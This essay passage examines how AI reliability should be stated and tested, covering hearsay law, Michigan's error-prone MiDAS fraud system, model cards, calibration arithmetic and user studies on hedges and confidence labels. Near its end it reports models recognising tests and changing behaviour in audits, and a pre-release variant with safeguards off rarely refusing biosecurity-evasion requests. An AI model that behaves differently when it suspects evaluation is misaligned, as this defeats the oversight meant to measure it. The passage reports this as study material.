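Bellin proposes treating statements by AI as hearsay instead. A witness generally can't testify about what another person told them outside court, and Bellin would extend this to what an AI told them. Some AI evidence would still be admissible under the exceptions to the hearsay rule. The committee thinks the existing rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. This objection to Bellin's plan is weaker than it seems, since courts exclude hearsay precisely when the other side can't question the speaker. A harder problem is that the exceptions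 were developed for human speakers, and the reasons for believing a person may not apply to a chatbot.

### Michigan's fraud system

Public bodies can presume that a machine is right without a court's involvement. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. For nearly two years, the agency could use MiDAS to accuse a claimant, find against them and impose a penalty without any member of staff looking at the case.

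Some errors arose because MiDAS spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks, then lost the job and correctly reported no earnings for the remaining seven. The average is $600 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden $600 in each week on benefits.

The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days, MiDAS treated the silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

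When the agency first reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings, it concluded that 93 percent were wrong. Robert Charette reported the results of a fuller review in IEEE Spectrum in 2018:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent, were false. These error rates cover only the people the agency accused, not all claimants. Like Horizon, which was right about most branches, MiDAS may have been right about most claims even though most of the agency's accusations were false.

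Findings that involved staff were wrong 44 percent of the time, about half as often as the rest, which suggests that human review helped. We can't tell how much, because the cases that reached staff may have differed from the others. The error rate was still very high. Staff may have deferred to the system, as in automation bias, or may have seen only the figures from MiDAS. A reviewer looking at $600 a week would need the actual pay dates to discover that the claimant had told the truth.

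Many claimants could have supplied those dates, since they had payslips or a former employer who could confirm when the job ended. The subpostmasters, by contrast, needed records that Fujitsu held. The agency might have cleared many claimants with a phone call before the finding. Instead, it left them to discover the accusation and disprove it, sometimes after the state had already begun taking their money.

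## How can developers state reliability domain by domain?

The draft note to Rule 707 would have American courts consider whether anyone had tested an AI system in circumstances similar to the case. The woman with the settlement offer needs the same information about her chatbot, and its developer is usually best placed to provide it. An honest statement would list the domains the developer has tested and, for each one, how often the system is right and wrong, how uncertain those figures are, and when they stop applying.

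### From datasheets to model cards

Electronics manufacturers publish datasheets that describe how a component performs under different test conditions. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed releasing each machine learning model with a similar record, one or two pages long. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports that developers had until then mainly compared models by their scores on a whole test set. A model card breaks the results down by the groups, equipment and surroundings that might affect them. It also gives the model's version, its intended uses, and the uses that people might try but shouldn't.

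Overall scores can hide serious failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite Joy Buolamwini, who found as a graduate student that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

Even separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people might not reveal poor results for darker-skinned women. In a 1976 lawsuit, Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Similarly, a chatbot could do well on tax questions overall and in Spanish overall, but badly on tax questions in Spanish.

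The first two model cards described a program that detected smiles and one that detected toxic comments. Each program did only one task, so unlike a chatbot's developers, its developers didn't have to decide which subjects to test.

### Choosing the domains and the questions

Any boundary between domains is partly arbitrary, and a badly chosen one can hide a weakness. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 97 percent of 900 questions about federal filing deadlines, but only 60 percent of 100 questions about state deadlines. It scores 93 percent if the two are combined into one domain called "filing deadlines". Developers who draw boundaries after seeing the results can hide almost any weakness this way, so they should publish the boundaries before testing. They should also split a domain if testing shows that error rates within it are very different.

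Users must also be able to tell which domain their question belongs to before they know the answer. They can recognize a question about "state filing deadlines", but someone who hasn't studied law can't tell which questions count as "simple legal questions".

The test questions should resemble the ones users ask, which often leave out facts that an exam would supply. OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. But a random sample would contain very few questions on rare subjects. If one question in 10,000 concerns a deadline for a wage claim, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one. The developer therefore has to sample each domain separately.

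OpenAI also tests newer models on cases that users have flagged. These are useful for checking whether a new version still makes mistakes people complained about, but the error rate on them isn't the error rate in ordinary use. They also leave out mistakes nobody noticed. If the woman believes a wrong deadline, she has no reason to flag the answer.

### What counts as an error

A developer can report the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a false claim, and the two rates may be very different. If each claim has a 1 percent chance of being false, and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one false claim. OpenAI reported both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of answers with at least one major error. The second figure is usually more useful to someone about to act on an answer.

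There are also different types of error. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that the company tested factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", which are errors about material the model has been given. A chatbot might answer questions about employment law accurately but describe a clause that isn't in the woman's contract.

The way a developer scores refusals can reverse the meaning of a test result. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes a passage saying that OpenAI counts refusals as successes in tests of knowledge that could help or harm people. This makes sense when the aim is a cautious upper limit on what a dangerous model could do. If a developer scored legal advice the same way, the chatbot's refusals would count as correct answers.

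The graders make mistakes too. OpenAI used a language model with web access to find errors. If such a grader misses half the errors and never flags a correct claim, the true error rate is twice the reported one. The developer can estimate how often the grader is wrong by asking human experts to grade some of the same answers without seeing the grader's marks.

### Accuracy, guessing and calibration

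Accuracy is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly. It doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know", although the wrong answer can do much more harm. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company compares two of its older models on a test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
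| Declined | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but its guess rate is much higher. Of the questions it did not get right, o4-mini answered 99 percent wrongly (75 ÷ 76) instead of leaving them unanswered. For GPT-5-thinking-mini, the figure was 33 percent (26 ÷ 78).

A model can also answer but state how confident it is. Model calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the model is right. To measure it, researchers usually sort the answers into groups with similar stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

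expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right in group − average confidence in group|

Σ means adding up over all groups, and the vertical bars mean ignoring whether the difference is positive or negative. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 75 right, then gives another 100 with 60 percent confidence and gets 65 right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, and each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

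A model can have a low calibration error and still often be wrong. A model that is right half the time and assigns 50 percent confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero.

The figure can also mislead if it covers several domains. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 80 percent, but its answers are right 95 percent of the time about legal terms and 65 percent of the time about deadlines. With equal numbers of each, 80 percent of its answers are right overall, so it appears perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is 15 points too low for legal terms, which invites distrust, and 15 points too high for deadlines.

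### How uncertain the figures are

A test covers only a sample of the questions people might ask, so a score needs a margin of uncertainty. For a reasonably large sample of independent questions, the usual 95 percent margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions)

If a system gets 90 percent of 100 questions right, that score has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Quadrupling the number of questions to 400 halves the margin to about 3 points. A developer who divides law into 20 narrow domains therefore needs many more questions in total to measure each one well.

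The formula fails when a system makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If a system has made no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 trials without an error, the limit is about 1 percent.

The rule estimates the highest error rate at which a perfect score would still have at least a 5 percent chance. If the error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n. For example, with an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A single error in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

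By the same arithmetic, testing alone could never show that a design meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. That would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, so engineers rely heavily on analysing the design.

These calculations account only for random sampling error. If all 300 questions concern deadlines in California, the result provides little evidence about Texas. If they are 300 rewordings of one question, they may provide little more evidence than a single question would.

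### One model in four domains

The figures in this table are invented. The developer has tested one model on 500 questions in each of three domains, and calculated the calibration error from the answers it gave:

| Domain | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy, with margin | Guess rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up unpaid wages | 490 | 4 | 6 | 98% ± 1 | 40% | 1 point |
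| Explaining legal terms | 475 | 15 | 10 | 95% ± 2 | 60% | 2 points |
| Finding filing deadlines | 310 | 171 | 19 | 62% ± 4 | 90% | 27 points |
| Deciding whether to settle | Not measurable | Not measurable | Not measurable | Not measurable | Not measurable | Not measurable |

The model answered 1,275 of the 1,500 questions correctly, but this 85 percent average doesn't show how weak it is on deadlines. Users couldn't spot that weakness from the model's own confidence either, because it is off by 27 points on those questions.

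The average also depends on the mix of questions, so a developer could raise it without improving the model. If 80 percent of the questions had concerned legal terms, 15 percent wages and 5 percent deadlines, the same model would have averaged about 94 percent.

The last row is marked "not measurable" because there are no agreed right answers to compare the advice with. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, make a similar point about life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments. They also warn that a chatbot's versatility can create an illusion of general competence, which hides its weaknesses in particular domains. Leaving the row out would help preserve that illusion.

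A developer could label a domain unmeasurable to avoid publishing a bad score, so it should explain why it can't measure the domain. It should also test the parts that have answers, such as whether advice states the law correctly. "Not tested" should be a separate label, because it describes a gap the developer could fill.

### Stating where the figures stop

Makers of automated cars have a well-developed way of stating limits. J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines a system's operational design domain as the conditions in which its makers designed it to work, which can include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. When German regulators approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2021, for instance, it could drive only on suitable stretches of motorway, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Within those limits, the driver could attend to something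 else. The car had to detect when it was about to leave them and alert the driver to take over.

A chatbot's developer could define its limits by subject, place, language and date. Outside them, the chatbot could warn the user, decline to answer, or suggest consulting a lawyer. Recognizing these limits is harder for a chatbot than for a car, which can measure its speed and find its position on a map. A chatbot has to work out what kind of question it has been asked, and a conversation that begins with a legal definition may turn into a request for settlement advice a few messages later.

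Limits can also be too narrow. If the model in the table refused all legal questions because it is unreliable on deadlines, users would lose its explanations of legal terms, which are right 95 percent of the time. An operational design domain is just a statement of the conditions the makers intended the system for, so it deserves trust only when it comes with test results for those conditions.

The reliability figures apply only to the version and configuration the developer tested. A score achieved with web search on may not hold with it off. Mitchell and colleagues wanted each model card to identify the version so that readers could match known bugs to the right model.

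OpenAI has come fairly close to repeating its tests for each version. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has headings for health and hallucinations. The company used the same headings in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October.

Published figures can also be wrong. On 22 September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had set up the earlier evaluations incorrectly. It recorded the revision in a public change log, which is good practice because anyone who had relied on the old scores could find out about the error.

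### What the newest system cards cover

System cards are long documents that AI companies publish with new models. They contain much more testing than the original model cards, but most of it concerns whether a model is dangerous or disobedient. In the GPT-6 Astra card, about 50 pages cover the model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) and how well people can monitor its reasoning. Health takes up about two pages and hallucinations about one. The card has no section on law or personal finance like the one on health.

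OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also reports capabilities by domain, covering biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These categories help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs, but they don't help the woman judge whether to believe the model's answer about a deadline.

Anthropic's cards have a similar emphasis. In its September card, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with earlier models on several named cybersecurity tests. A passage from the November card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), comes closer to a useful statement of reliability. After an exercise in which teams worked on biology problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the model was "highly capable" of supporting literature review and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated" about how novel an idea was. Given that, a scientist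 could use the model to find papers but ask a colleague whether an idea is new. An error rate for each task would make the statement more useful.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro was much shorter. It listed scores on standard tests and warned that the model might hallucinate, but gave no hallucination rates for law, medicine or other subjects people seek advice on.

When companies do publish figures on everyday advice, they may combine domains. Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that, according to OpenAI, the model made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from 20 percent of claims to 9.5 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.95 percent. The combined figure could also obscure a lack of progress in one domain. If the old model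 made 1,000 false claims in each subject and the new one made 200 in medicine, 300 in finance and 925 in law, the total would fall by exactly 52.5 percent, but false claims in law would fall by only 7.5 percent.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to state how accurate their systems are. Under Article 15, "high-risk" AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the system's intended purpose and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must describe how well it performs for particular groups of people.

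These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and decisions about public benefits. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, it delays them to 2 August 2028.

An employer that buys software to rank job applicants should then receive an accuracy figure with it, which would make an "elaborate random number generator" harder to sell. But the Act doesn't set a minimum score or require separate figures for every domain, so a provider might still comply by reporting a flattering average. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, not to the applicants being ranked. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about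 a settlement, so these two articles probably wouldn't help the woman.

### Who should do the testing

Developers' published figures can make a system look more reliable than it is. A model may have seen the test questions in training, as happened with OpenAI's old programming test. A company can also choose the test its model does best on. New, secret questions make both problems less likely.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures come from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should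 measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Those audits examine a model's conduct more than its knowledge. A model that suspects a test can't recall a filing deadline it doesn't know, but it might check its work more carefully or guess less often. The best safeguard is to grade a sample of answers from ordinary use after release and compare the error rate with the one in the published statement. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reports that in May 2025 OpenAI opened an online hub for safety results, which it planned to update periodically because system cards give figures only at launch.

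Vagueness is a harder problem because it can be profitable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has the heading "A new standard for professional work", which nobody could test without knowing which work and which standard. A company that publishes its 62 percent score on deadlines may lose customers to a rival that publishes only an average.

Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people to rate an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant, first without a label and then with one showing low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. People trusted the unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate rating. If they treat accuracy the same way, a company with a poor product gains by publishing nothing, while a company with an excellent one gains by publishing. Customers could eventually learn to be suspicious of unlabelled products,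 but only if labels became common enough for them to notice when one was missing. A legal duty to publish would remove the advantage of staying silent more quickly.

Outside testers can reduce a developer's control over the results. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all the requests. With full safeguards, the model had refused throughout. Outside testers can therefore find a fault in time for the developer to fix it, although this case concerned misuse and not the accuracy of advice.

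SecureBio could test the model before release only because OpenAI gave it access, and a tester that needs access to future models has a reason to soften its criticism. Aviation regulators are in a stronger position because a manufacturer can't sell an airliner without their approval.

Outsiders also face practical obstacles. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A score that includes these cases may fairly measure what users get, but not Fable 5 itself. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would keep all prompts for 30 days. They wanted to keep the questions secret so that the test would be hard to game, but this left them with fewer results to publish.

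Only developers can see what people really ask their AI systems. A developer could supply a large set of real questions with personal details removed, and an independent body could then choose the sample, grade the answers and publish every result, including the bad ones.

Even an accurate statement might lead people to trust a system more than they should. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people trusted products more when the rating appeared as text than as a graphic, so trust depended on the label's format as well as its content. A table of percentages and margins could make a developer look rigorous, and readers might assume the same rigor in domains the developer hasn't measured. Someone who sees 98 percent for wages and 95 percent for legal terms may feel reassured about the settlement advice too, even though its row contains no score.

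## Do statements about reliability change what people rely on?

Suppose the woman with the settlement offer sees a notice that her chatbot finds the right filing deadline only 62 percent of the time. She may say she trusts it less, check the deadline on an official page, or do neither. Experiments on such notices measure different outcomes, and a notice can change one without changing the others.

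Besides stated trust and reliance, some experiments measure appropriate reliance, which means acting on the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. This outcome matters most to the person using the AI. A warning that makes people reject ten more answers has reduced their reliance, but it has helped them only if most of those answers were wrong and they found better ones.

Trust scores can be a poor guide to the other two outcomes. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid, controlled for how accurate the drivers thought the tool's estimates were and found that their trust scores had no significant effect on how much they intended to rely on it.

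### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured all three outcomes. They asked 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw an AI search engine's answers, four of which were wrong. For some of these participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "It's not clear, but".

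| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willing to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |
| AI, no hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI, "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |

The first-person hedge reduced people's agreement with the AI and made their answers more accurate. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. Neither hedge changed how trustworthy people thought the system was, although the first-person one made them less willing to use it. Measuring perceived trustworthiness alone would therefore not have shown the improvement in accuracy.

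The hedges helped even though Kim and colleagues placed them at random, so that a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. They probably helped because they led people to consult other sources. When an answer began with "I'm not sure", participants were less likely to say they had used it and more likely to say they had searched the internet. Since people without the AI did best, almost anything that encouraged independent research would have raised scores.

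With a better AI, the same hedges could do harm. An exploratory analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong, "It's not clear, but" raised participants' accuracy from 33 to 48 percent. When the AI was right, it lowered their accuracy from 95 to 83 percent. If those effects stayed the same for a more accurate AI, the overall change would be:

change in accuracy = share of AI answers that are wrong × 15 points − share that are right × 12 points

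The hedge adds 1 to 2 points when the AI is 50 percent accurate and subtracts about 9 when it is 90 percent accurate. The first-person hedge did less harm when the AI was right (92 to 89 percent) and would have no net effect if the AI were right about 74 percent of the time. These figures are rough, because people might respond differently to an AI they knew to be good. But they show why a developer shouldn't use the same warning in domains where its model is strong and domains where it is weak.

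### When people have nowhere else to turn

A warning also does little for someone who has no better source. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see those probabilities.

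One measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The three models scored between 75 and 78 percent, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59 or 60. The models therefore had useful information about their own mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

Longer explanations also made participants more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Speed may have a similar effect, since Digital Citizen's *People may trust AI too much because it sounds confident* reports that people take fast answers as a sign of confidence. These cues can counteract a statement about reliability.

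The model's wording changed people's confidence in its answers as intended. Their confidence was lowest with "not sure", higher with "somewhat sure", and highest with "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording reflects its internal confidence by keeping only the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

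But their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialised knowledge the questions required, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

An earlier experiment with a conventional prediction system had a similar result. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing the system's confidence changed how much people trusted each prediction, but didn't improve the decisions they made with its help.

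Unlike these participants, those in Kim and colleagues' study could search the internet. The woman can look up a filing deadline, so a warning about deadlines could help her. A warning about the settlement advice will help her less if she can't reach a lawyer.

Links to sources let people check an AI's answers, though many people don't open them. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, by Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants clicked a link for only about a third of the answers they saw.

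### What does "85 percent confident" mean?

The largest of these experiments found only small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as one that gave the drug's usual starting dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Participants saw the answer by itself or with sources, a confidence signal, or both. The confidence signal was a label (high or low), a percentage (85 or 30), or a phrase in the answer.

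People who saw a high-confidence signal rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 among those who saw a low-confidence signal. The signals had similar effects across all three topics, and medical answers received the lowest accuracy ratings whether they were right or wrong. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer made a significant difference to trust. The experiment didn't measure whether participants would act on the answer.

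Interviews with eight users suggest one reason for the weak effect. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was how much of the answer was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already "double-checked" and she didn't need to, so even an accurate score could lead her to check less.

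The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues reported that people reading IPCC sentences took these terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, even when they could consult the definitions. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range. A later study found the same pattern in 24 countries.

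This lesson probably applies to chatbots. An answer that says "very likely" and adds "right about 9 times in 10 on questions like this" should be harder to misread than one that gives only the phrase or an unexplained percentage. Defining the phrase on a separate page would probably do little, because readers underused the IPCC's definitions even when they had them.

Stating uncertainty about a fact reduced people's trust in the numbers and their source only slightly in five experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues in 2020. The experiments tested a version of a worry developers may have, that users will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. The 5,780 participants, some of them recruited through the BBC News website, read facts about subjects such as unemployment and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty when it was stated.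 Verbal statements caused most of the fall in trust, and numerical ranges had little effect.

That is reassuring for a statistics office, whose figures usually deserve trust despite their margins of error, but less so for a chatbot's developer, who needs people to trust an answer much less when it is probably wrong. Numbers may also affect trust differently for AI. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, answers with a confidence percentage received the lowest trust ratings, significantly below answers with a verbal confidence label, though the difference was small.

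IPCC authors also assess the evidence behind each statement and agree on the term for how certain it is. Chatbots generate "I'm sure" automatically, and the phrase may have little to do with how often they are right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models at the time systematically failed to express uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers. A fixed vocabulary for chatbots would help only if the developer had checked each phrase against the model's accuracy in the relevant domain.

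### Accuracy figures for the whole system

A developer could instead state how often the system is right overall. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) measured what people said about a model and how often they changed their own predictions to match it. Trust depended on both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed, and the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure.

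People may also treat any accuracy figure as a recommendation. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to detect deceptive texts with help from a program that was right 87 percent of the time. The researchers told some of them that it was less accurate, and trust fell slightly as the claimed accuracy fell. But even people who read that the program was right 50 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss, trusted its predictions more than people who saw no figure did.

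The extra trust was useful here because the program was good and the 50 percent claim was false, but it would have been a mistake if the program really had been right half the time. Explaining the 50 percent figure as a frequency lowered trust by about 10 percent, to roughly the level of people who saw no figure.

Other ways of explaining a percentage may not work as well. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked people to decide on loan applications before and after seeing an AI's advice, and used an analogy to explain the AI's accuracy to some of them. The analogies didn't help people follow the advice when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. An overall accuracy figure gives little help with that choice, however well people understand it, because it is the same for every answer.

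### Disclosed limitations and traffic lights

General descriptions of a system's weaknesses seem to have modest effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

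Compared with the group that knew least, people who saw the warning rated individual predictions differently, but the warning had no reliable effect on their answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system. The particular cases people saw accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how closely their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, while the introductory information added about 3 percent. This match didn't improve over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues measured ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would change what someone did about a suspicious mole.

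Simple labels have larger effects on ratings. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants labelled with a red, yellow or green light, which summarised how well each product met seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. Better labels increased trust, acceptance, and willingness to use and pay for the product. As in Pfeuffer's earlier experiment with privacy labels, people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with an intermediate rating.

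These results also show how easily a label could mislead people and give an AI another way to borrow credibility. Pfeuffer assigned the lights at random and didn't tell participants how the seven criteria combined into one colour, yet the lights strongly affected their ratings. The criteria include privacy and transparency as well as technical robustness. A chatbot could therefore earn a green light partly for protecting people's data, and the woman might take the light as a reason to believe the settlement advice.

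### Warnings that wear off or spread

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but people use chatbots for months. In 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues reported a three-week field experiment on the privacy warnings that appear when people install phone apps. People heeded the warnings much less over time, though the decline was slower when their appearance kept changing. People may also come to heed a chatbot's disclaimer less if every answer ends with the same one.

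This makes it hard to interpret the most favorable result for a permanent disclaimer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three interventions on two sets of difficult questions. On questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen improved appropriate reliance without significantly slowing people down. Highlighting the words the model was uncertain about, or withholding its direct answer, only reduced over-reliance, and it slowed people down. The study can't show whether people would still notice the disclaimer on their hundredth question.

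When participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale. It fell more if the answer had come with a high-confidence signal. This loss of trust may be justified in the domain where the error occurred, but it could spread to domains where the chatbot is good.

Even asking users to report errors can reduce trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, had people review a program that located objects in photographs. Those who corrected the program's outlines thought it less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All groups thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. The difference between the groups disappeared in a more subjective task, choosing the words that best showed a text's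 topic. A chatbot that asks users to correct the deadlines it gives them might therefore lose more trust than its errors justify.

### Telling people where a system fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) is the closest existing test of domain-by-domain statements, though it didn't use a chatbot. In the study, 225 participants had an AI's help in spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some also saw descriptions of how the AI performed on particular groups of cases, such as a type of image it often got wrong.

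The descriptions improved people's accuracy in two ways. They helped some participants override the AI where it tended to fail, although this effect varied a lot between conditions. They also led participants to rely on the AI more often for cases without a description. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* suggests that an AI seems more reliable when its common errors fall into predictable groups. Unlike a general warning, such descriptions could therefore reduce both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust.

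The second effect could mislead people if the descriptions are incomplete. A user who sees a warning about deadlines might assume that everything without a warning is safe, including advice nobody has tested. This is another reason to label untested domains.

The table ranks the interventions by how strong the evidence is that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Experiments count for more if they measured people's decisions and used something like a chatbot.

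| Intervention, strongest evidence first | Effect on decisions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" before an answer | More right answers | The AI was wrong half the time |
| Links to sources | Less reliance on wrong answers | Many people don't open them |
| Descriptions of known failures | More accurate decisions | Uneven effects, and no chatbot |
| Permanent disclaimer | More appropriate reliance on LSAT questions | May wear off |
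| Overall accuracy figure | Changes how often people follow the system | Doesn't identify the wrong answers |
| Confidence score for each answer | No gain in accuracy | People interpret it differently |
| Disclosed limitations and trustworthiness labels | Not measured | Evidence consists of ratings |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Descriptions of known failures would move up if they worked as well in a chatbot as they did for birds and satellite images.

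### The missing experiment

No trial seems to have given chatbot users separate reliability figures for different domains and measured whether they relied on the chatbot more where the figures were higher. Two studies come close. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) reports human results from an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which AI agents had labels such as "law" or "mathematics". People relied on confidently worded answers 83 percent of the time in law and about 7 percentage points more often in mathematics. But the questions changed along with the labels, so either could explain the difference.

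In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, when the chatbot was wrong, participants who trusted it more gave less accurate answers, while those who thought the question was hard for a chatbot gave more accurate ones. This also hints that a reliability statement might help if it could make people recognise which questions are hard for a chatbot. The finding is only a correlation, though, and people who recognise hard questions may differ in other ways.

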